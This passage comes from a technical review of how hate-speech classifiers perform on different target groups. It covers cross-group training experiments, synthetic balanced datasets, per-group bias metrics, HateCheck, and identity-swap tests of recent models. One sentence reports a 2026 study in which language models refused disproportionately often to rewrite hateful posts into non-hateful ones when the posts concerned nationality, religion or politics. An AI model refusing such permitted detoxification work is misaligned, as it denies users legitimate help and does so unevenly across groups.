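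Two features of the design may distort the size of the fall in scores. Yoder and colleagues appear to have copied posts before dividing each corpus into training and test parts, so some test posts may also have been in the training data. That would raise scores on the group seen in training. But they also put posts attacking Asian women in the corpora for both Asian people and women, which raises scores on other groups.

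Because Muslims and Arabs share one label, the experiment cannot show whether a classifier trained on hatred of Muslims also detects hatred of Arabs. The merged corpus probably contains little about Arabs as such, since four of its ten most typical words are forms of "Islam" or "Muslim" and none is a form of "Arab".

### Demographic category and social power

Classifiers did better on a new group if it belonged to the same demographic category as the group in their training data. To test this, Yoder and colleagues combined the posts into three corpora, for race and ethnicity, gender and sexuality, and religion. F1 sometimes fell by almost half when a classifier trained on one category was tested on another. The fall was largest when classifiers trained on race or religion were tested on attacks on gender or sexuality. It was smaller between race and religion, probably because people attack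 Jews, Muslims and Arabs in both racial and religious terms.

They also compared hate speech against dominant groups, such as men, Christians and white people, with hate speech against marginalised groups. Some theorists argue that the two are different kinds of speech, because hate speech against dominant groups has no history of violence and oppression behind it. If so, a classifier trained on one kind should do badly on the other. Scores fell less than they did between categories, especially when classifiers trained on hate against marginalised groups were tested on hate against dominant ones. However, the marginalised corpus was 21 times as large, which probably helped those classifiers.

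In a second test, they replaced hate against dominant groups in seven datasets with other hateful posts, keeping the size and hateful share the same. Removing any set of groups makes the remaining posts more alike, so as a control they also removed hate against marginalised or other groups of similar frequency.

| Removed groups | Datasets where classifiers improved | Datasets where they got worse |
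|---|---|---|
| Dominant groups | 2 of 7 (HateXplain and the tweets of ElSherief and colleagues) | none reported |
| Control groups | 2 of 7 (HateXplain and Civil Comments) | 1 of 7 (SBIC) |

Removing hate against dominant groups helped no more often than removing other hate. The test is fairly weak because these datasets contain few attacks on dominant groups and the removal changed few posts.

### Later models and groups left out of training

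DistilBERT dates from 2019, and later experiments repeat only parts of the 2022 design. *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness* (2024) describes tests on groups left out of training. In one, classifiers train on Civil Comments posts about seven groups, including Jews and Christians, and are tested on posts about Muslims and white people. In another, they train on MHS without the religion and sexual orientation categories and are tested on those two. If the 2022 results still hold, the second test should be harder, because its training data includes no attacks on any religion.

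In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) studied how a newer model handles familiar kinds of abuse when they target an unfamiliar group. In real posts, writers compare Muslims to terrorists far more often than they compare women to terrorists, so a classifier may recognise the comparison only when the post mentions Muslims. To avoid such imbalances, the researchers started from PLEAD, a dataset in which annotators marked the words that name a target and the words that threaten or demean it. They then had language models write about 364,000 posts in which every target appears equally often with every threat or insult.

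They trained Gemma 2, a model with nine billion parameters, to find threatening words. The table shows its F1.

| Training posts | Tested on real posts | Tested on balanced posts |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 73.8 | 56.6 |
| Balanced | 73.0 | 76.1 |

The real posts used to train the model contained every threat in the balanced test, but the model missed many of those threats when they appeared with a different target. For example, it caught a call to shoot people in a post about lesbians but missed the same call in a post about Indigenous Australians. The newer model therefore has a milder form of the problem that Yoder and colleagues found. Some balanced posts join unrelated phrases awkwardly, which may account for part of the gap.

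Calabrese and colleagues also tested the full task of detecting and classifying hate speech, with some targets and insults that did not appear in the training posts. The new targets included Arab Americans, Pacific Islanders and Ukrainians. Replacing 75% of the real training posts with balanced ones raised F1 by 2.5 to 3.4 points, but the best model scored only 50. The gain covers eight tests, only some of which involve new groups, so it does not measure how well the models handle new groups alone. The test labels were correct in only 76% of the posts that an expert checked.

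Larger models reduce the problem but don't remove it. Cheremetiev and colleagues found that classifiers built on larger language models did better on unfamiliar datasets. A model that needs no hate-speech training depends less on how evenly a dataset covers groups. Still, *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found that replacing only the group named in a hateful test sentence changed how four recent models classified 0.9% to 10.5% of sentences. Researchers also appear to be reusing the 2022 corpora for newer models. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of political bias in language models, tests them on 13,320 posts, with 666 hateful and 666 harmless ones for each of ten groups.

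### A classifier that names the target

Many older datasets have no target labels, and a program that could add them would make those datasets easier to compare. Sachdeva and colleagues trained such a program on the 39,565 MHS comments that passed their quality checks. It predicts which of eight categories a comment concerns, whether or not the comment is hateful. On held-out MHS comments, its F1 scores were between 70 and 85 for gender, race, sexual orientation and religion, and lower for the four less common categories.

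They then tested it on HateCheck's artificial sentences and on the posts in the Gab Hate Corpus that attack a group. The last column shows recall estimated from the published accuracy, F1 and share of posts in each category.

| Category, from most to least common in MHS | F1 on HateCheck | F1 on Gab | Gab posts in the category that the classifier found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 95 | 64 | 55% |
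| Race | 93 | 62 | 48% |
| Sexual orientation | 97 | 78 | 73% |
| Religion | 94 | 77 | 75% |
| National origin | 94 | 40 | 29% |
| Politics | not tested | 56 | 46% |
| Disability | 96 | 24 | 14% |

The published figures imply that about 242 Gab posts targeted disability and that the classifier made 218 errors in this category. Since F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + errors), an F1 of 24 means the classifier found about 34 of the 242. Its accuracy for the category was still 97%, because very few of the posts are about disability.

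The four most common categories in MHS have the four highest scores on Gab. A category's share of the Gab posts matters less. The classifier found 73% of the sexual orientation posts, though they make up only 5% of the Gab posts, not far above disability's 3%. The high HateCheck scores are weak evidence of performance on real posts, because HateCheck's sentences usually name the group outright.

A second model predicted specific groups within race and gender. It scored 72 for Black people and about 65 for women, but missed many comments about Middle Eastern people, Pacific Islanders and Native Americans, who are rare in MHS. A researcher who labelled the targets in an older dataset with such a model would undercount these groups and could wrongly conclude that the dataset hardly covers them. The number of examples is not the only influence, since the model recognised comments about transgender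 people much better than comments about men, although the two are about equally common.

### Adding harmless posts that mention a group

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt to reduce a classifier's false alarms. The classifier, trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, treated words such as "gay" as signs of toxicity. According to slides on the method published by Data Council, a data-engineering conference, a sentence announcing a gay and lesbian film festival got a toxicity score of 0.82 out of 1.

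The repair was to add harmless text containing the same words, taken from Wikipedia articles. Suppose a word appears in N training comments, of which t are toxic, and the toxic share across the whole dataset is p. The number of harmless examples needed to bring the word's toxic share down to the average is:

harmless examples needed = t / p − N

If 60 of 100 comments containing an identity term are toxic and the average across all comments is 10%, bringing the term down to that average takes 500 more harmless examples (60 / 0.1 − 100). Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 examples to the original 127,820, an increase of 3.6%. The added examples came from Wikipedia articles, which the team assumed were harmless without having people label them. They reported that this reduced the bias without lowering the classifier's overall quality.

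The method takes little effort, but it adds no hateful examples to the training data. A classifier that misses hatred of disabled people because it was trained on too few examples would still miss it. It might even miss more, because every added sentence about disabled people would be harmless.

### Adding hateful posts about rare targets

Casula and Tonelli also tried to reduce misses. They took 1,000 random MHS comments, about the size of a small hate-speech dataset, and tried several ways of adding roughly 30,000 synthetic ones. The least demanding was to replace, insert, swap or delete words in the original comments. They also had four fairly small language models write new comments, and in some versions requested an equal number for each of seven target categories. They then discarded new comments if a classifier trained on the original 1,000 gave them a different label from the intended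 one.

The table shows F1 for hateful comments in each category. The last column is for the mixture of edited and generated comments that did best overall.

| Category | 1,000 comments only | Same comments repeated | Edited copies | Edited and generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 69.6 | 74.0 | 77.1 | 77.8 |
| Gender | 63.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 | 69.5 |
| Sexual orientation | 75.6 | 78.7 | 80.6 | 81.5 |
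| Religion | 48.5 | 57.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| National origin | 49.7 | 56.8 | 58.2 | 59.6 |
| Disability | 69.8 | 73.2 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| Age | 54.5 | 55.5 | 58.9 | 58.8 |

Religion gained 14.3 points in all, but 8.6 of them came from repeating the original comments. The first classifier had probably not learned all it could from its 1,000 examples. Edited copies did better than any set of generated comments used alone for every category except age, and they needed a small fraction of the computing.

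The first column also shows that rarity alone doesn't explain the classifier's performance. Disability is one of the rarer categories in MHS, but the classifier handled it far better than religion or national origin. Casula and Tonelli suggest that those two are harder because they are broad categories, and people attack each religion or country in different ways. More examples of attacks on Muslims may therefore do little to help a classifier detect attacks on Hindus.

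Requesting a balance of categories did not produce a balanced set of comments. Two annotators read samples of the generated comments and found that only 36% to 66% were about the category requested, depending on the model and method. More realistic comments did not necessarily make better training data. The annotators found no realistic comments in their sample from one of the sets that trained the best classifiers.

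The best training method also differed between MHS and HateCheck. The mixture in the last column did worse than edited copies alone for all seven groups in HateCheck. A different mixture, with comments from another language model, did best there and raised F1 by 3 to 11 points over edited copies.

### PersonaHate and balance across 34 groups

The training set in *PersonaHate* has 67,452 synthetic posts, half of them hateful, covering 34 groups. Each group has between 854 and 1,000 hateful posts. Eight language models wrote the posts and six automated judges labelled them, with at least four votes needed for a hateful label. In a check of 400 posts, the judges' labels matched the majority of three human annotators 87% of the time.

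PersonaHate tested classifiers on HateXplain, MHS, Davidson and colleagues' tweets, and HateBenchSet. Trained only on the synthetic posts, DeBERTa-v3 reached an average F1 of 77.5, close to the 78.6 of Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model without that training. DeBERTa-v3 processed posts about 96 times as fast. PersonaHate also reported significant gains in average F1 for all the existing models it trained further.

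HateBenchSet, however, consists of machine-written posts about the same 34 groups. The table below adds an average over the three benchmarks with human-written posts, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | All four benchmarks, before and after | Three human-written benchmarks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | 71.1 → 75.4 | 69.6 → 71.6 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | 71.4 → 74.2 | 69.1 → 69.8 |
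| LFTW-RoBERTa | 75.2 → 77.3 | 73.8 → 73.8 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 78.5 → 79.0 | 77.1 → 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7 → 78.4 | 68.2 → 75.9 |

The first four were already hate-speech or toxicity classifiers. Most of their gain was on machine-written posts, and two of them did no better on human-written posts after the extra training. Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, gained nearly eight points on both measures. Balanced synthetic posts therefore seem much more useful for a model with no hate-speech training than for one that has already learned from human-written examples. HateXplain is not a fully independent test, because the team also used it to choose the four-vote rule.

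### All groups or only the weak one

If a classifier does badly on one group, engineers could add training examples about that group alone. *PersonaHate* compared this with training on all 34 groups. The experiment used Qwen 2.5, a very small language model, and covered the 12 groups on which the model scored low on HateBenchSet.

| Target group (F1) | No training | About 2,000 posts on this group | About 67,000 posts on all groups |
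|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | 25.5 | 73.3 | 87.9 |
| Muslims | 37.9 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| People with physical disabilities | 9.8 | 57.0 | 75.5 |
| Women | 23.3 | 55.2 | 79.6 |
| Christians | 33.7 | 37.7 | 86.5 |
| Men | 38.5 | 41.1 | 84.5 |
| Average of all 12 | 28.1 | 55.6 | 79.9 |

Training on all groups was better for each of the 12 groups, but it also used over 30 times as many posts, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of covering many groups from the benefit of more data. Training on all groups also doesn't mean giving up the posts on the weak group, since the full set includes them.

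Another experiment held the number of posts fixed and varied how many groups they covered and how many language models wrote the posts. It used DeBERTa-v3 and averaged F1 over the four benchmarks.

| Posts | Groups | Language models that wrote them | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 64.5 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 8 | 70.8 |
| 2,000 | 34 | 8 | 72.6 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 1 | 72.4 |
| 10,000 | 34 | 1 | 74.7 |
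| 10,000 | 5 | 8 | 76.4 |

Covering all 34 groups raised the score by about two points with either 2,000 or 10,000 posts. Using eight language models instead of one to write the posts raised it by six points with 2,000 posts and four with 10,000, so adding models helped more than adding groups. The team also reports a 10.2-point gain from covering more groups, but that figure compares 2,000 posts about one group with 10,000 posts about 34.

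None of these tests shows how best to spend a fixed budget to improve a classifier's performance on a group it handles poorly. A direct test could train one classifier on 2,000 posts about Muslims and another on 2,000 posts spread over all groups, then compare how well they detect attacks on Muslims. Yoder and colleagues' results suggest that adding posts about other groups in the same category would be a useful compromise.

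### Limits of synthetic balance

A balanced dataset covers only the groups on its list. *PersonaHate* includes Jews, Muslims and Middle Eastern people, but Arabs, Romani people, caste groups and the Fulani of West Africa have no entries of their own. Each of its 34 groups gets about 3% of the posts, a mix that no real platform is likely to have. That may suit engineers who do not know which groups people will attack, but those who know that most of the hate on their platform is against Muslims, for instance, have reason to choose a different mix.

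Labels can also be less reliable for some groups than for others, even when each group has the same number of examples. The automated judges called 23% of the generated posts about Muslims hateful and 11% of those about gay people. The posts may have differed, but the judges may also share the uneven sensitivity to these two groups that *Rating the Raters* found in language models. If the judges miss some kinds of attack on gay people, any 1,000 hateful examples they choose will lack those attacks.

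Synthetic posts are most attractive when a group has only recently become a target and few real examples exist. PersonaHate tested this on a benchmark of six newer topics, including hatred of Asian people and of old people during the Covid-19 pandemic. Further training on 540 generated posts about these topics raised Llama 3.1 8B's overall F1 from 61.0 to 76.7, and its score on hatred of old people from 49.8 to 68.5. GPT-4o mini scored 69.8 overall without extra training. A small batch of posts can therefore update a classifier quickly, but the six topics were known in advance, and in practice somebody has to notice a new target first. Language models may also write poor imitations of slurs and coded phrases that appeared after their own training.

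Calabrese and colleagues' results are another reason to include real posts in the training data. When they trained models only on synthetic posts, F1 on real posts fell by nearly 30 points. When a quarter of the training posts were real, models that had to mark the target and the insult lost less than two points, but models that predicted only an overall label lost 12.

Engineers can also collect real posts and have a language model label them, which keeps the original wording and mix of targets. Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, tried this with the datasets of Davidson and colleagues, Basile and colleagues, and HateXplain. They trained BERT on one dataset and transferred it to another, covering all six ordered pairs. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random hateful post above a random harmless one, so guessing gives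 0.5.

| Training after the move | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.672 |
| BERT's own confident guesses about the new posts | 0.647 |
| Llama 3's confident labels for the new posts | 0.861 |
| Machine labels and 2,000 human labels (best version for each move) | 0.914 |

Between 200 and 800 human labels were enough to beat the best method that used none. The last figure is slightly optimistic because the best version for each move was chosen by its test score. The three datasets differ in how they define hate as well as in their targets, so the gains are not all due to learning about new groups.

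The new posts in this experiment came from datasets in which 41% to 53% of the test posts were labelled hateful. A random sample of a platform's posts would contain a far smaller share of hateful ones, so engineers would still need search terms to find real attacks on a rarely targeted group.

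## Tests of false alarms and missed hate by group

Researchers can also test the same classifier on posts about different groups. Some compare its scores on real posts about each group. Others write one sentence, repeat it with a different group each time, and check whether the classifier's answer changes. Either way, it helps to separate false alarms from misses, because removing harmless posts about gay people is a different problem from letting through attacks on them.

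### Three measures for each group

Borkan and colleagues proposed three measures that do not depend on the cut-off for flagging a post. Each is a version of AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks hateful posts above harmless ones. They differ in which posts they compare.

| Measure | Hateful posts | Harmless posts | What a low score points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | about the group | about the group | trouble telling hate from harmless talk about the group |
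| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | not about the group | about the group | false alarms |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | about the group | not about the group | misses |

Suppose a classifier gives these scores to 16 invented posts.

| Posts | Scores |
|---|---|
| Harmless, about Muslims | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 |
| Hateful, about Muslims | 0.8, 0.85, 0.9, 0.95 |
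| Harmless, not about Muslims | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 |
| Hateful, not about Muslims | 0.5, 0.65, 0.8, 0.9 |

The BPSN AUC for Muslims is calculated by comparing each harmless post about Muslims with each hateful post about somebody else. The hateful post scores higher in 4 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 13 of the 16 comparisons, so the BPSN AUC is 0.81. Subgroup AUC and BNSP AUC are both 1.0, and the AUC for all 16 posts is 0.95, which hides the low BPSN AUC.

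No single cut-off sorts all of these posts correctly. A cut-off of 0.45 correctly sorts every post that is not about Muslims but flags two of the four harmless posts about Muslims. Raising it to 0.75 removes those false alarms but misses two attacks on other groups.

Borkan and colleagues used the measures to compare two versions of Perspective on 77,000 template sentences containing 50 identity words. In the earlier version, the BPSN AUC was 0.43 for "homosexual" and 0.57 for "gay". An AUC of 0.43 means that, more than half the time, Perspective rated a harmless sentence with the word as more toxic than a toxic sentence without it. In the later version, the AUC was 0.91 for "homosexual" and 0.84 for "gay". Misses were rare in both versions.

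Between the two versions, Google had used Dixon and colleagues' method to add harmless training text containing certain identity words. On short real comments, the scores improved for most groups, but not for Black or Asian people, for whom Google had added no such text. This is fairly good evidence that the false alarms came from the training data. On comments of all lengths, the two versions differed much less.

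Mathew and colleagues applied the three measures to HateXplain, with hateful and offensive posts merged. They combined the scores for ten groups, m₁ to m₁₀, with a power mean that gives the most weight to the worst ones:

summary = ((m₁⁻⁵ + m₂⁻⁵ + … + m₁₀⁻⁵) / 10)^(−1/5)

If nine groups score 0.85 and one scores 0.55, the ordinary average is 0.82 and the power mean is 0.76.

BERT's summary scores were 0.76 for Subgroup AUC, 0.71 for BPSN AUC and 0.76 for BNSP AUC, so false alarms were its main weakness. Training it to focus on the words that annotators had highlighted raised the first two scores to 0.81 and 0.75 and left the third at 0.76. Even the best model had a Subgroup AUC of only about 0.7 for Asian people, and harmless posts about Hispanic people seemed especially likely to trigger false alarms. The figures for rarer groups are imprecise because the test set is a tenth of the data,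 so a group with 100 posts in HateXplain would have only about ten in the test set.

The measures also depend on whether posts are correctly labeled as mentioning a group. Reyero Lobo and colleagues found that annotators missed some mentions in Civil Comments. When that happens, the post counts as background for the group it is about.

### HateCheck and its seven groups

Real posts about different groups also differ in topic and wording, so a gap in error rates between groups may have little to do with the groups themselves. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, avoided this problem by writing their own test sentences. They interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate, and reviewed earlier research to find where classifiers tend to fail. From this they wrote 29 tests. Eighteen contain hateful sentences, such as threats and hate phrased as a question.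 The other 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as a reply that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it.

Röttger and colleagues generated most of the sentences from templates with a blank for the group, which they filled with women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators read each sentence. The team then removed templates that had produced unclear cases, which left 3,728 sentences.

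The table shows accuracy on the 421 template sentences for each group. Since 325 of the 421 are hateful, a classifier that flagged nothing would score 23%.

| Target group | BERT trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets | BERT trained on Founta and colleagues' tweets | Perspective, December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9% | 52.3% | 80.5% |
| Trans people | 69.1% | 69.4% | 80.8% |
| Gay people | 73.9% | 74.3% | 80.8% |
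| Black people | 69.8% | 72.2% | 80.5% |
| Disabled people | 71.0% | 37.1% | 79.8% |
| Muslims | 72.2% | 73.6% | 79.6% |
| Immigrants | 70.5% | 58.9% | 80.5% |

The two BERT classifiers have the same design but different training data, which is probably why one does so badly on women and the other on disabled people. The number of examples explains only part of this. Yu and colleagues' dictionary matched 23% of the hateful tweets in Davidson and colleagues' data to gender, so attacks on women were not scarce. A more likely cause is that Röttger and colleagues counted tweets labelled merely offensive as harmless, and many insults to women probably have that label. In Founta and colleagues' data, the dictionary matched only about 1% of hateful tweets to disability, which fits the low score for disabled people. But it also matched only about 1% to religion, and the classifier did almost as well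 on Muslims as on any group.

Perspective's scores are nearly equal across groups, but it still made many errors. Over the whole test, it correctly classified about 90% of the hateful sentences but only 48% of the harmless ones.

HateCheck's seven groups don't include Jewish people or Arabs. Muslims are the only religious group tested, and Black people are the only racial group. The definition of hate speech in *HateCheck* also covers age and pregnancy, but none of the test sentences do. Filling the blanks with "Jewish people" would be easy, but it would test only insults and threats that fit any group. Testing for conspiracy theories about Jews would require new sentences. Röttger and colleagues recommend adding more groups, hate specific to one group, and attacks on combined identities such as Black women.

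### The same sentence with a different group

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* used the 421 templates to test four language models in September 2026. All four had at least 95% balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences), so they would have scored well on an ordinary test.

The researchers calculated an excess error for each group, comparing it with the other six groups on the same template:

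excess error = error on this group − average error on the other six groups

An error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. If a model misses only the version of a sentence about women, the excess for women is 1 on that template, and the excess for each other group is −1/6. The figures below are the average excess over the templates, in percentage points. The brackets show 95% intervals, which the researchers calculated by resampling the templates 2,000 times.

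| Model | Excess misses, women | Excess misses, immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 8.3 [5.4, 11.2] | 2.9 [1.0, 5.1] |
| DeepSeek Flash | 4.4 [2.3, 6.6] | 0.8 [−0.6, 2.3] |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.6 [0.4, 3.1] | −0.2 [−1.0, 0.7] |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.6 [−0.1, 1.5] | −0.2 [−0.4, 0.0] |

Three of the four models missed hate against women significantly more often than the same hate against other groups. The only other significantly higher miss rate was Hy4's for hate against immigrants.

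The models also gave a short reason for each answer. For 22 of the 30 templates on which Hy4 missed hate against women, its stated reason was that the sentence expressed personal dislike or targeted one individual. When the same template named another group, its stated reason included a protected characteristic. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer.

Language may explain part of this gap. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the identity, so swapping the group can change what a sentence means. This difference in meaning cannot explain all of the misses, because Hy4 also missed sentences that call women in general sickening.

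False alarms differed less by group. GLM-5.3-Flash flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 false alarms about Black people were sentences with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves. HateCheck includes such sentences for only some groups. When the comparison used identical templates, the gap was 3.6 points [0.2, 7.8], so most of the original gap came from the mix of test sentences. The same could be true of other benchmarks whose harmless posts differ in kind between groups.

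### Llama Guard 3 on 34 groups

HateBenchSet covers many more groups than HateCheck. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had six language models write its posts, then labelled the posts by hand using the United Nations' definition of hate speech, which protects everyone. *PersonaHate* ran Llama Guard 3, Meta's open safety classifier, on the whole set.

| Category | F1 | Hateful posts missed | Flagged posts that were harmless | Posts |
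|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 89.6 | 14.9% | 5.3% | 1,663 |
| Origin | 87.8 | 17.3% | 6.6% | 1,157 |
| Disability | 85.1 | 18.8% | 10.6% | 1,167 |
| Gender | 84.2 | 22.7% | 7.6% | 1,362 |
| Race | 83.4 | 20.5% | 12.3% | 1,578 |
| Sexuality | 78.3 | 27.0% | 15.6% | 911 |

F1 ranged from 92.8 for Christians to 63.5 for straight people. Other low scores included 73.8 for men, 79.1 for Native Americans and 80.2 for Asian people. Groups average about 230 posts each, so chance could explain differences of a few points but not the 29-point gap between the highest and lowest scores.

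Some of the gap between categories may come from differences in the share of posts that are hateful. Becker, Jongen and Kolbe regenerated the dataset in 2026, and that share ranged from about 38% to 53% by group. A classifier that catches 80% of hateful posts and flags 8% of harmless ones would have an F1 of 85.5 if 53% of posts were hateful and 82.9 if 38% were. This difference is much too small to explain the score for straight people.

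One possible explanation is that training data contains few attacks on straight people and men because they are dominant groups. HateXplain, for example, has fewer than 100 posts for each. But it also has fewer than 100 for Christians, who have the highest score. The classifier may also have learned rules under which insults to dominant groups seldom count as hate, but Christians don't fit this explanation either, unless the rules treat all religions alike. The posts themselves might also be milder or harder to judge.

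A second classifier makes the last explanation less likely, at least for men. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to label the original HateBenchSet posts. Its F1 scores were among the highest for Christians (95.9), Mormons (95.5) and men (91.5), and lowest for Asian people (75.4), Black people (76.1) and non-binary people (77.1). Since GPT-5-mini could recognise attacks on men in this dataset, Llama Guard 3's low score for them probably reflects how that model was built.

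The two models also tend to make opposite errors. GPT-5-mini flagged 748 harmless posts and missed 270 hateful ones, while Llama Guard 3 had high precision and lower recall. Both results would make sense if models are more likely to flag posts about marginalised groups than posts about dominant ones. A model that flags too much would then raise false alarms mostly on marginalised groups, and a model that flags too little would mostly miss attacks on dominant ones. F1 scores cannot confirm this because they combine both kinds of error.

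### Gemma 3 on real posts

Precision and recall by group can separate the two kinds of error. *Navigating the digital spectrum* reports both for eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, using its balanced selection of Yoder and colleagues' posts. Because each group has as many hateful posts as harmless ones, the false-alarm rate follows from the published scores:

false-alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

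For LGBTQ+ people, Gemma 3 27B has a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 0.59, so its false-alarm rate is 0.96 × 0.41 / 0.59, or about 67%. The table gives the same calculation for all ten groups. Like Subgroup AUC, the AUC compares hateful and harmless posts within each group.

| Target group | Hateful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged (approximate) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ people | 4% | 67% | 0.74 |
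| Jewish people | 15% | 54% | 0.71 |
| Latino people | 17% | 47% | 0.73 |
| Black people | 20% | 63% | 0.64 |
| Asian people | 27% | 43% | 0.70 |
| Muslims | 31% | 50% | 0.64 |
| White people | 31% | 52% | 0.64 |
| Men | 32% | 38% | 0.70 |
| Christians | 40% | 25% | 0.75 |
| Women | 41% | 46% | 0.60 |

Gemma ranks hateful posts above harmless ones about equally well for LGBTQ+ people and for Christians. But at the same cut-off, it flags most harmless posts about LGBTQ+ people and misses many attacks on Christians. Using a different cut-off for each group would make these error rates more similar, if the operator could tell which group each post is about. It would help little with posts about women, because Gemma barely separates the hateful ones from the harmless ones.

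Other models also had weak results for women. Across all eight models, the average AUC was 0.57 for women, 0.58 for Black people and 0.69 for LGBTQ+ people. Women had the most posts of any group in Yoder and colleagues' corpora, so a shortage of examples in hate-speech datasets is an unlikely cause. Inconsistent test labels might be a cause, since annotators' stereotypes about a group affect how they label posts about it, and the test posts come from several datasets that define hate differently.

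In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts without the hate. The models refused disproportionately often when the posts attacked people for their nationality, religion or political ideology.

### Training data or the list of protected groups

Researchers can trace a gap between groups to training data if they can change the data and keep everything else the same, as with the two BERT classifiers. For Llama Guard 3, GPT-5-mini and the four models in the identity-swap test, the researchers had only the finished models. Retraining such a model on balanced data may raise a low score for one group, but that would not prove that a shortage of examples caused the low score, since extra examples can also make up for unclear rules.

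The definition of hate speech given to a model can by itself widen a gap between groups. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* repeated its test after adding HateCheck's definition to the prompt. The definition lists national origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Some of the reasons Hy4 gave mentioned that immigrants were not on the list. The training data had not changed, so the wording of the definition must have caused the increase. The definition lists sex, but Hy4's excess misses for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points, which could be chance.

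Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025), in *Classification is a RAG problem*, tested the effect of rules on a larger scale. They put three new groups into HateCheck's templates: Trump voters, homeless people and furries, a subculture of people who identify with animal characters. Each group had 354 hateful and 106 harmless sentences. The table shows F1 when each system used only its hate-speech categories. A system that flagged every sentence about a new group would have an F1 of 87.

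| System | Original HateCheck | Trump voters | Furries | Homeless people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 99.6 | 89.4 | 87.3 | 99.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 88.7 | 21.1 | 32.9 | 65.1 |
| Perspective | 85.1 | 8.6 | 20.8 | 13.2 |
| Contextual Policy Engine | 98.8 | 94.7 | 97.9 | 99.0 |

Perspective flagged most of the attacks on Trump voters as abusive, but few as attacks on an identity. The published figures imply that its identity-attack score caught about 16 of the 354 attacks, while its full set of scores, which includes general toxicity, caught about 250. Whether the low identity-attack count is an error depends on whether Trump voters should count as a protected group.

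The Contextual Policy Engine, which Willats and colleagues built at Contextual AI, looks up passages in a written policy and has a language model apply them. To cover the new groups, they added three entries to the policy, without retraining. When they took a group back out of the policy, the engine classified 97% to 99% of the sentences about it as allowed.

Changing the list also affected groups that stayed on it. After Willats and colleagues removed homeless people from the policy, the engine caught 85% of the attacks on Trump voters, down from 94%.
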